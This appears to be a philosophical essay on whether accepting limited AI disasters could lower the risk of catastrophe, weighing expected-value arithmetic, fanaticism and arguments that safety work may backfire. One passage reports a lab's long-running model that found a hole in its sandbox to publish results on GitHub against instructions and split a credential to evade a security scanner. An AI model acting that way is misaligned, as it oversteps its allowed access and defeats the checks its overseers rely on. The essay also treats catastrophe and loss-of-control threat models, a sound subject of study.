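# Accepting Limited AI Disasters to Lower the Risk of Catastrophe

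## What is being traded, and the ways of accepting a disaster

An artificial intelligence (AI) system could kill many people without threatening humanity's survival. Some philosophers, and at least one head of an AI company, have suggested that such a disaster might leave the world safer by teaching engineers how AI systems fail or frightening governments into restraining them before something far worse happened. If so, it may be a mistake to prevent every accident. The trade is to accept harm to some people, often likely and soon, in exchange for a lower chance of a later catastrophe for everyone.

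Suppose, as a running example, that an AI developer has a new system ready for release, and its managers know that releasing it will probably lead to about 1,000 deaths. Some staff want to release it anyway. The engineers among them think the failures will show them how to build the next system safely. Others expect the deaths to alarm the public so much that governments step in. Both groups believe the release would reduce the chance of a later catastrophe that could kill all 8 billion people alive.

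At least one leader in the AI industry holds a similar belief, according to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell has said publicly that the head of an AI company told him in private that governments will not intervene until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the nuclear accident of 1986. The executive regarded that as the best case, since the alternative was a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. Gardels quotes the remark at length in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, and NDTV gives a shorter version in *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Russell does not name the executive, and it is unclear how many other industry leaders agree. Such a disaster may happen whether or not anyone wants it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, thinks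 an AI Chernobyl is only a matter of time, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*.

### Disaster, catastrophe and the link between them

A *limited disaster* is an event in which AI causes serious harm, including deaths, but from which humanity recovers. A *catastrophe* is human extinction, near-extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. By these definitions, an accident that killed half of humanity would still be a limited disaster if the survivors rebuilt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes a similar distinction between "painful setbacks for humanity" and "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

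*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, is the paper at the centre of the philosophical debate, and it uses a narrower definition. It counts extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. It leaves out a future in which AI systems govern permanently but allow people a good deal of personal freedom, which the broader definition includes. The paper also uses the word "catastrophe" for any case in which AI kills millions or more, and many such cases would be limited disasters in the sense given above.

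The *risk-reduction premise* is the claim that a limited disaster, or the policy that permits it, lowers the probability of catastrophe. The disaster and the policy need to be judged separately, because an accident might frighten governments into acting while the lax rules that allowed it might speed up dangerous work elsewhere.

Supporters of the premise can appeal to two mechanisms. One is the *learning route*, in which engineers learn from a disaster how systems fail and how to fix them. OpenAI follows a milder version of this idea, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases systems in steps and studies what happens, on the theory that when AI improves gradually, experience with the current system is the way to make the next one safe.

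OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this worked for a model designed to run on its own for very long periods. Staff began using it internally, under monitoring. In one test they instructed it to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results publicly on GitHub. In another test it split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything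 they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

The episode is decent evidence that people learn things from real failures that they miss in advance testing. But these lessons came from a small trial that the company could stop, and nobody died. The engineers in the running case would have to explain what they could learn from 1,000 deaths that they couldn't learn from a trial like this one.

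On the *political route*, a disaster leads governments or companies to restrain AI development. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne quote a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that industries have submitted to the state in wartime because everyone understood there was an emergency, and that AI had not yet produced one. An accident might create such an emergency. According to Cappelen and colleagues, it could convince people that AI systems are too dangerous to develop further, and give rivals who distrust one another something obvious to agree on, such as a ban on the capability that caused the damage.

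The routes can work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to produce a ban if a tweak to the system could not easily have prevented it. The learning route requires nearly the opposite, a fault that engineers can find and correct. If the developer in the running case quickly repaired its system after the 1,000 deaths and explained the repair convincingly, it would have learned something but also given governments a reason not to intervene. The staff who favour release therefore agree on what to do, but they rely on predictions that may not both come true.

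A limited disaster also differs from a *warning shot*, which is a harmful or nearly harmful event that persuades people of a larger danger while there is still time to act. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, defines the term differently, as any public display of misalignment (AI behaviour at odds with what people intended) that falls short of an existential disaster. The definition based on persuasion is more useful here because it makes clear that deaths alone are not enough. A scenario in Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* would be a limited disaster but not a warning shot. In it, an AI kills several thousand intensive-care patients after deciding that this would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, and by the time investigators find the true cause, much of the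 public has moved on.

### Five things "accepting" can mean

People who talk of accepting a disaster may have any of five acts in mind.

*Exploiting an accident after it has happened* is the most limited way of accepting a disaster. Suppose an AI system that controls hospital ventilators fails and patients die. Campaigners who had nothing to do with the system then cite the deaths in pressing for a ban on more powerful models. Cappelen and colleagues call this accident leveraging and want safety researchers to do more of it. The campaigners can no longer prevent the deaths. A near miss could serve the same purpose without any deaths. In principle, a faked accident could too, but that would be defrauding the public, not accepting a disaster.

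*Declining to prevent an accident* means not stopping it when one could. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that would keep an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. An engineer who left that technology switched off, hoping the city's destruction would lead to a ban, would be accepting a disaster in this sense. The category needs a limit, because nobody does everything possible to prevent every accident, and on a loose reading everyone is always allowing them. In a December 2025 reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose a stricter notion that applies above all to someone who knew they could have prevented the accident and from whom others would ordinarily expect help. This describes the engineer, but not a member of the public who never took up safety research.

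*Loosening precautions* makes accidents more likely without choosing any particular one. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in a response to the same paper, describes a regulator who fears a catastrophe from AI but knows that nobody has the political power to pass a ban. He thinks an accident would build support for one, so he reads the safety rules as requiring little. A second regulator might read the rules the same way to promote economic growth. The companies they oversee would notice no difference, but Vredenburgh argues that on some moral views the difference in intention matters. Whole systems of regulation can also be looser or tighter. A licensing regime requires a company to show that its product is safe before releasing it, while a liability regime lets the company release the product first and makes it pay for any damage afterwards.

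In *releasing a system despite foreseen harm*, the agent's own act leads to the deaths. The running case, unmodified, is of this kind. The developer has no particular victims in mind and would perhaps be glad if the estimate of 1,000 deaths proved wrong, but it releases the product knowing that people will probably die. Carmakers also sell products that they know will be involved in fatal crashes, but the benefit of a car doesn't depend on those crashes. The staff who count on public alarm are relying on the deaths to cause it.

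*Deliberately causing harm* goes further. Some of the developer's staff might secretly disable a safeguard, or use the system to attack a power grid, in order to kill people and frighten the public, and their plan would fail if nobody died.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these acts. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred describe the proposal of Cappelen and colleagues as "allowing and leveraging" accidents. They consider explicit leveraging closer to terrorism than their own alternative, which is to let rapid automation put people out of work and then channel the anger into a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they favour working hard for a ban once an accident has happened, and that nothing in their proposal supports causing an accident, or allowing one in the strict sense. This correction is fair but incomplete. Their original paper also says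 that people who take leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability after the fact to licensing before release, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. Anyone who preferred liability for that reason would be loosening precautions as well as exploiting accidents.

Hoping for a disaster is an attitude and belongs to none of the five. The executive whom Russell quotes called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, but he is not reported to have done anything to bring one about. A safety engineer might spend every working day preventing accidents and still privately think that one would do some good. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, calls such hope callous and says that it distracts people from prevention. One reader replied that campaigners could avoid the discomfort by hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", moments when the public and policymakers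 happen to be paying attention. Whether a hope is callous or decent does not settle what anyone may do, so a decent hope would not excuse a reckless release.

### One sum, different verdicts

The argument for accepting a disaster usually relies on *expected value*. To find the expected value of an act, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. If only lives count, a one-in-ten chance of 500 deaths is exactly as bad as 50 certain deaths. For the trade at issue, the sum has a simple form:

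expected lives saved = (fall in the probability of catastrophe × lives lost in a catastrophe) − expected deaths from accepting the disaster

*Consequentialism* is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. On the simplest version, the right act is the one with the highest expected value. *Deontology* is the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. Many deontologists express this through *constraints*, which are moral rules against treating people in certain ways, such as killing them.

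The formula has no term for who did what. If withholding a safeguard, relaxing a rule, releasing the system and sabotaging it would each cause 1,000 deaths and lower the probability of catastrophe by the same amount, all four would receive the same score. Exploiting a past accident would score higher for the same reduction, because it adds no deaths. If the probability of catastrophe fell enough, the formula would favour all five acts. Most moral views other than the simplest consequentialism would distinguish between them. These views would generally permit the campaigners to cite the hospital deaths and forbid the staff to attack the power grid, but they would disagree about much in between, including the release in the running case.

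A careful consequentialist would also distinguish the acts, but for practical reasons. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that it is hard to use an accident convincingly to argue for safety after doing nothing to prevent it. If sabotage came to light, it could discredit the demand for regulation, and the probability of catastrophe would then fall less or not at all. These reasons matter only because they change the expected outcomes. When the expected outcomes are the same, consequentialism gives a death that someone failed to prevent the same weight as one that someone arranged.

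Anyone deciding whether the developer may go ahead must therefore answer three questions. The first is how far the probability of catastrophe must fall to outweigh the loss of 1,000 lives. The second is whether the risk-reduction premise is true. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives reason to doubt it, because a disaster that humanity survives would almost have to come from an AI much weaker than the kind that threatens everyone, and companies could present the disaster as a reason to build smarter systems faster. The third is whether a favourable calculation would be enough to justify the release. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm significantly more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not prove necessary. Their doubt rests partly on uncertainty about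 the benefit and partly on an objection to the means, and the objection would remain even if the staff turned out to be right about the risk.

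## The expected-value case and its break-even point

The staff who favour the release disagree about how the 1,000 deaths would help, but they all rely on one argument. A reconstruction of it needs four premises:

1. A limited disaster would cost H lives.
2. A catastrophe would cost C lives.
3. Accepting the disaster would lower the probability of catastrophe by d.
4. People should choose the option with the best expected outcome.

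Together, these premises imply that the developer should accept the disaster whenever d × C exceeds H. H is an expected number of deaths, and d is the net fall in the probability of catastrophe, after subtracting any increase the disaster would cause. The fourth premise is the moral one, and someone who believes in moral constraints could reject it while accepting the other three.

The *break-even reduction* is H divided by C, the value of d at which the two sides balance. In the running case it is 1,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1.25 in 10 million. The argument favours the release if the release would lower the probability of catastrophe by more than that. For a disaster that killed 1 million people, the break-even reduction is 1.25 in 10,000, which is still only one-eightieth of a percentage point.

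These thresholds look very easy to meet. Suppose the release would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.99%. That reduction is 800 times the break-even reduction for 1,000 deaths, and it saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Anyone who thinks the deaths would noticeably improve how the world handles AI will find it hard to avoid the conclusion.

The result is also suspect because it follows so easily. The formula would justify any disaster that lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point and killed fewer than 80 million people. If the risk started at 10%, accepting one break-even disaster after another until the risk reached zero would kill 800 million people for certain, in order to remove a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone.

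Because C is so large, the result depends almost entirely on d, which nobody can estimate nearly precisely enough. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19% for human extinction by the same date. The gap between these two similar figures is more than 180,000 times the break-even reduction in the running case. An error of that size in d could make a release look well worthwhile when it is a mistake. The developer would supply the estimate, and it also makes money from the product.

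### Counting people who do not yet exist

The sums so far count only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and many philosophers regard that as most of the loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, the population would be 10²³. If the stars' energy instead powered computers running simulated human minds, there could be about 10³⁸ lives in each century.

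If C is 10²³, the break-even reduction in risk falls to 1 in 10²⁰ for 1,000 deaths and 1 in 10¹⁷ for 1 million deaths. If C is 10³⁸, the figures are 1 in 10³⁵ and 1 in 10³². These reductions could be even smaller, because both values of C count only about one century of a settled supercluster and a civilisation might last for billions of years.

Bostrom asked whether humanity should hurry towards such a future. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Each second of delay forgoes the potential for more than ten trillion lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing across all lives, could therefore shorten her goal to "Minimize existential risk!" Under that maxim, the 1,000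 deaths would matter only when choosing between options with equal existential risk. She would even accept a disaster that killed half of humanity, provided the survivors rebuilt and the probability of catastrophe fell by more than 4 in 100 trillion.

Many people will reply that never being born wrongs or harms nobody. On *person-affecting* views, moral concern is for people who exist or will exist anyway, so the absence of extra happy people is no loss. Bostrom says that for a utilitarian who holds such a view, extinction would be bad mainly because it would take perhaps 40 years of life from each person then alive, a harm he places on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease.

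The running case doesn't depend on the astronomical numbers that this reply removes, because its figure of 1.25 in 10 million is calculated without counting future generations. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a post on an effective altruism forum, makes a similar point about prevention in general. It argues that even if creating happy people has no value, 7.6 billion premature deaths would be bad enough to make fairly small reductions in risk worthwhile. Views that give future people partial weight fall between ignoring them and counting them fully. If each possible person counted for a billionth as much as a living one, 10²³ of them would still count as much as 10¹⁴ living people, over 12,000 times the present population.

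A person-affecting view does give more weight to the harm of delay. Bostrom points out that people now alive can only enjoy the benefits of advanced technology if it arrives before they die, so on this view speed must be weighed against safety. Suppose a ban won by the political route delayed by ten years a treatment that would have saved 100,000 people a year. The delay would add a million deaths to H, and the break-even reduction would rise from 1.25 in 10 million to about 1.25 in 10,000. Losses that the standard utilitarian can treat as negligible would matter to someone who cares mainly about the living.

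Future people may also belong in H. The victims of a limited disaster would have had children and grandchildren, and whether those losses last depends on whether the population recovers. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) study this question with standard population models and conclude that the usual case for giving priority to preventing extinction assumes at least a partial recovery after smaller catastrophes. If the population recovered completely, later generations would be as large as before, and counting future people would increase only C. If it never recovered, the death of one person in 8 million would leave every later generation smaller by that fraction. Counting future people would then increase H and C in proportion, and the break-even reduction would return to 1.25 in 10 million.

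### Thorstad's criticisms of the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that future people count in full, but he disputes how many of them anyone can expect to save. One target of his paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) is a later claim by Bostrom that if the Earth has room for 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The multiplication is correct, but the risk in it is the total risk over the billion years those lives would take. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving every century of that period, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century, whereas many of those who worry about extinction put the present figure at 15 to 20%.

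Preventing one catastrophe therefore saves much less than the whole future, because people who survived AI would still face engineered pandemics and other later threats. If the total risk stayed at 20% per century, and Earth supported 10 billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives would be only about 40 billion, however long the planet remained habitable. Thorstad adds that the number of people a planet could hold is a poor guide to how many will be born. Fertility is already below the replacement rate in most developed countries, and one projection he cites, by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, has at most 20 to 30 billion future births.

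The table gives the break-even reduction for three sizes of disaster under these different values of C.

| Lives lost in a catastrophe | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | Half of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 1.25 in 10 million | 1.25 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 40 billion (20% risk every century) | 2.5 in 100 million | 2.5 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 10²³ (settled supercluster) | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 4 in 10¹⁴ |
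| 10³⁸ (simulated minds) | 1 in 10³⁵ | 1 in 10³² | 4 in 10²⁹ |

Thorstad's corrections greatly change the break-even point for the largest trades. With 40 billion lives at stake, a disaster that killed half of humanity would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points to break even, whereas before the corrections an undetectably small reduction was enough. The corrections hardly affect the running case, where the break-even reduction is still a fifth of what it was when only living people counted.

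Defenders of the larger numbers can assume that the danger is temporary. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* calculates how brief it would need to be. Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the risk stays at 20% per century for only two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, the action is worth as much as 16 extra centuries of human life at the present level. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same action is worth only a tenth of a century, because another catastrophe will probably destroy humanity before the period ends. The paper finds little reason to expect growing wisdom or wealth to end the danger soon, but it leaves aside whether advanced AI might.

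The blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes up that idea in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If humanity had only a 10% chance of ever being able to bring the risk close to zero, and only a 10% chance of lasting long enough to do so, the value of preventing extinction would fall by a factor of 100. But even a 0.01% chance of a future with 10⁵² happy people gives an expected number of 10⁴⁸, and dividing that by 100 makes no practical difference. One reader objected that the argument now works only if the dangerous technology is also what removes all the other dangers.

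That objection is especially awkward for the political route. If a disaster led to a lasting ban on advanced AI, the ban would also block the AI that was supposed to make the distant future safe. Supporters of the trade who want to use the astronomical figures must therefore hope for a temporary pause or some other way out of the dangerous period.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The blogger's reply relies on a small chance of an enormous number of lives. Critics call it *fanaticism* to let such chances outweigh any ordinary good. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which is worth about one happy day to him, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. He therefore expects to gain 100 days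 and lose only one, so he hands over the wallet. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with credible claims about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act might affect it, which makes the puzzle close to the trade discussed here.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks that a theory which tells Pascal to give a mugger his wallet for a tiny chance of a huge reward is still better than the alternatives. He defines fanaticism as the claim that for any sure gain, and any probability however tiny, some finite prize would be large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the sure gain. He admits that this seems absurd, but argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

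Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why fanaticism is hard to escape. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability about 0.1% lower, and so on. Each exchange looks good because it multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny increase in risk. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night. Anyone judging these exchanges must either accept the final ticket, reject one of the exchanges, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

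Someone could reject an exchange by holding that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point more happy years add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas reply that the worth of helping people here would then depend on how much good already exists elsewhere. If distant galaxies had long been full of happy lives, ending extreme poverty on Earth might be a trivial improvement. Beckstead and Thomas also acknowledge that fanaticism has its own problems with infinite prizes. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality.

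Because philosophers are so divided, a developer should be reluctant to kill people for a 1-in-10²⁰ improvement. But the charge of fanaticism fits the running case less well. In the mugging, the prize is extremely unlikely. In the running case, if the chance of catastrophe is about 10%, both catastrophe and survival are real possibilities whatever the developer does, and only the release's effect on the odds is small. A rule that ignores very unlikely outcomes would therefore not change the expected-value calculation. A stricter rule that ignores any tiny chance of the developer's own choice making the difference would rule out the trade, but it would also let the developer disregard a one-in-8-million chance that its product would cause the catastrophe.

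### The gain over the best alternative

The third premise has a more practical weakness, which is that it does not specify what the lower probability is lower than. Under expected value theory, as Wilkinson defines it, an option is worth choosing only if no other available option has a higher expected value. The relevant d is therefore the extra reduction that the disaster brings beyond the best alternative. The staff are likely to compare the release with doing nothing instead.

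Suppose the release would kill 1,000 people but lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a million compared with doing nothing. That reduction would save 8,000 lives in expectation, so the release is better than doing nothing. If harmless testing would achieve nine tenths of the same reduction, however, it would save 7,200 lives in expectation and kill nobody. The release would then save only 800 more lives than testing, which is fewer than the 1,000 people it would kill, so testing is better. If testing always achieved nine tenths of the release's reduction, the release would have to lower the probability by more than 1.25 in a million to justify the deaths, ten times the original break-even figure.

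A fair comparison should include the cost of testing. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that rate, $5 million would save 1,000 people. If the developer's testing budget would otherwise have gone to bed nets, the tests would have to cost more than $5 million to do as much harm as the release.

If the developer tests the system and then releases it anyway, the release may deserve credit for a tenth of its effect or for all of it, depending on how much that effect overlaps with the effect of testing. On the learning route the overlap is probably large, since engineers would look for the same faults in both cases, and OpenAI's monitored trial found some without any deaths. On the political route it may be smaller, because a laboratory report is unlikely to alarm the public as much as 1,000 deaths. The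 AI executive who told Stuart Russell that governments would not act before a Chernobyl-scale disaster was in effect claiming that every alternative is worth almost nothing. Campaigners who use near misses or past accidents are betting that these can persuade governments to act without such a disaster.

The comparison gives less reason for restraint to someone who sets C at 10²³. The last tenth of a one-in-a-million reduction would then be worth 10¹⁶ lives, and the 1,000 deaths would again be negligible. They would choose testing only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe at least as much as the release did.

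## The argument that preventing small accidents makes later ones worse

Harmless testing looks like a better choice than the release because it lowers the risk without killing anyone. That comparison assumes safety work does lower the risk. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024; final version in *Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that under certain conditions safety work raises the risk, because safeguards that keep an AI system from failing early may leave it to fail later, when it can do more damage. They offer the argument as a puzzle. Its conclusion seems incredible, so anyone who rejects it must decide which premise to give up.

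### The doomed climber

A rock climber starts up a cliff that a bystander is certain she cannot finish. Four feet off the ground, she asks the bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but she would still fall. The bystander should refuse, because a fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from near the top would kill her.

To apply this to AI, suppose a system is growing steadily more powerful and will certainly fail at some point. A safeguard that merely postponed the failure would be like the chalk. Certainty is a lot to assume, so the philosophers restate the argument in terms of expectations. There might be pillows and spikes at the foot of the cliff, in which case a particular high fall could do less harm than a particular low one. As long as higher falls are worse on average, the bystander should still refuse. This *non-deterministic* version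 of the argument has four premises:

1. *Certain failure:* a safety failure will occur.
2. *Getting worse:* the more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one expects the world to be.
3. *Comparison:* the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. *Common decency:* if one expects an act to make things go worse than not doing it, one should not do it.

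Together, the premises imply that people should not provide AI safety measures. The common decency premise has the same role here as the rule of choosing the best expected outcome has in the case for the release. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that some moral philosophers reject it as a general rule, for instance because they think people should keep certain promises even when the results are worse, but they consider rejecting it a rather desperate way out of the argument.

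For AI, the paper defines "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the release in the running case, with its 1,000 deaths, would not count. The philosophers say that other definitions would work but that the choice is delicate. If only extinction counted as failure, the certain failure premise would mean that humanity was doomed whatever anyone did. If a single death counted, the first failure might be too minor to change anything.

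They define the climber's failure as a fall to the ground that kills her, but the fall from four feet only breaks bones. By that definition the low fall is not a failure, and her first failure happens high on the cliff with or without chalk. The example works only if the low fall counts as a failure and also ends the climb.

### Which safety work resembles chalk

The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous later, and locking a door does not produce more powerful burglars. Aircraft maintenance checklists are a harder case, since they may have helped airlines move to larger planes, whose crashes kill more people. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh that harm, but they would worry more if the industry were moving towards vehicles that each carried millions of passengers.

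AI safety work may sometimes resemble chalk. Sterri and Skjelbred point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers value it for making models behave, but it has arguably also been crucial to making them reliable enough to sell. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar effect in cars, where drivers may respond to seat belts by taking more risks. Seat belts would be a mistake only if the extra risk cancelled out the protection.

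*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) distinguishes research that improves only a model's safety from research that also improves its general capabilities. It recommends that researchers report both effects, so that others can judge whether the total risk has fallen. This would help identify the work that most resembles chalk, which is safety work that also raises capabilities, but it would not refute the comparison premise. A safeguard that added nothing to a system's capabilities could still delay the first failure while other people kept making AI more powerful.

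The premise does not hold if everyone stops making AI more powerful, because a later failure would then involve a system no more powerful than an early one. A halt is like persuading the climber to stay at four feet rather than handing her chalk. On an online forum, one reader objected that Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's paper had left out the main safety measure under discussion, which was to pause or halt development. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* attributes such a proposal to others as well as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to everyone's life.

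This objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it. The philosophers list a ban on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their conclusion. They are criticizing safety work done while AI development continues, and some people who do such work take the argument seriously. Another forum reader admitted that it applied to their own proposed alignment methods.

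### Optimism and mitigation

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. An optimist denies that failure is certain. Expecting fewer accidents is not enough, because a longer wait for the next accident gives AI more time to grow powerful. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and if there is no limit to the damage AI could do, safety must eventually come arbitrarily close to perfect.

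The philosophers give several reasons to doubt that it can. One, which they call *bottlenecking*, is that every safeguard relies at some point on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a power switch, and each of these can be only so reliable. Another is a *perfection barrier*. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas causing damage requires no aim.

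The philosophers use *equilibrium fluctuation* to answer the hope that powerful AI will itself make AI safer. They argue that even if the power to protect and the power to harm grow at the same rate, and the power to protect is usually greater, the power to harm will sometimes pull ahead. There will be a disaster whenever it does, and the later that happens, the worse the disaster will be.

These points make it hard to believe that anyone could prevent failure forever. A safeguard with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 years. But it has a 99% chance of lasting ten years, and that may be long enough for engineers to replace it with something better. Bottlenecks are also less of a problem when safeguards do not share a weak point. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will both fail together once in 10,000 times.

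The premise of certain failure rules out complete success from the start, and many people work on safety because they hope for complete success. A forum reader asked whether the premise simply assumes the conclusion. It does not go that far, because an event that kills 10,000 people is far less severe than the end of humanity.

*Mitigation* accepts that accidents will happen and limits the harm they do, like a net under a climber. If the net is good enough, a higher fall need not be a worse one, and the "getting worse" premise is false. The philosophers reply that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and switches as prevention, and that undoing harm takes more precision than causing it. It is extremely difficult to cancel the ripples from a rock thrown into a pond, for example, and a death cannot be reversed at all.

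They add that mitigation could make matters worse by spreading failures out in time, even if their average date stayed the same. Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the number of years before it happens. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If it is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the expected damage is 125 units, the average of 25 and 225. It rises because a failure in year 15 does 125 units more damage than one in year 10, while a failure in year 5 does only 75 units less.

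The philosophers concede that handles bolted to the cliff could both help the climber up and give her something to grab as she falls. She would get higher than she would without them but could expect a gentler fall, so providing them might be an excellent idea. Much real safety work may be like this. The monitor that OpenAI added to its long-running model helped make the company willing to restore access, and it is also meant to catch the model when it misbehaves. The argument gives no general reason to leave out such a monitor.

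### The village, the town and the city

A holist agrees that safety measures may make the first failure worse but thinks it is a mistake to look only at that failure. Holism fits better as a challenge to the getting worse premise than as a challenge to the comparison premise, which is how Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present it. The holist accepts that AI will be more powerful when it first fails but denies that this determines how well everything goes overall.

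The philosophers illustrate the point with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone can save the village but not the town or the city. If she saves it, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Anyone whose goal was to make the first successful attack as small as possible would therefore let the village die. Letting it die is plainly wrong, since saving it reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000.

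If a catastrophe is coming whatever people do, the same reasoning seems to favour preventing every smaller accident on the way. The philosophers answer that nobody can be sure of a catastrophe. A superintelligent AI might ignore humanity, much as people mostly ignore ants. Given that uncertainty, losing the village might help save the town, perhaps because the town would tighten its security. On the example's figures, losing the village would be worthwhile if it gave the town more than a one-in-15 chance of escaping an otherwise certain attack. If it could save both the town and the city, a chance of about one in 200 would be enough.

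They also argue that preventing accidents could hasten a catastrophe that is bound to happen. If AI seems safe, it will attract more money, and developers will build the dangerous systems sooner. People would then lose years they would have lived had development been slower. This is possible, but whether that loss outweighs the lives saved by preventing accidents depends on how strongly investors respond to safety. The philosophers conclude only that the answer is unclear.

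Another kind of holist thinks the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, justify even a serious risk of catastrophe. The philosophers find this too speculative, because an AI that could cure cancer could also design a terrible virus.

The most awkward version of holism for supporters of the release concerns learning. A climber may learn little from a minor fall but change her methods after breaking her ankle, so the chalk could do some good by making her first fall more instructive. The philosophers reply that if giving her chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. They also say that bottlenecks slow learning, since people and organisations may be unable to apply the lessons of one incident as fast as AI changes.

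That reply also weakens the learning route. If engineers cannot learn fast enough from a large failure, it is hard to see why they would learn enough from the 1,000 deaths in the running case. The argument against safety measures depends on the early failure stopping or improving what comes after it, and slow learning makes that less likely.

A footnote raises the political version of the same problem. Perhaps only the larger failure would frighten people into giving up climbing forever. The philosophers call this view "somewhat naive" but admit they have no decisive answer to it. Two of them, Cappelen and Hawthorne, come much closer to the view in their later paper with Goldstein.

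### A city saved and humanity lost

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive the development of AI. Scientific barriers could prevent anyone from building extremely powerful systems, or governments could ban them (a *cultural plateau*). If such systems did appear, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (*oversight*). Accidents mainly affect the chances of a ban.

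The main example is the *Crucial Scenario*. In 2030 a safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody acts to stop AI from becoming more capable. By 2040 developers have built a system that can bypass the old safety technology, and it destroys humanity. The assumption is that governments would have banned the research in time if the city had been destroyed.

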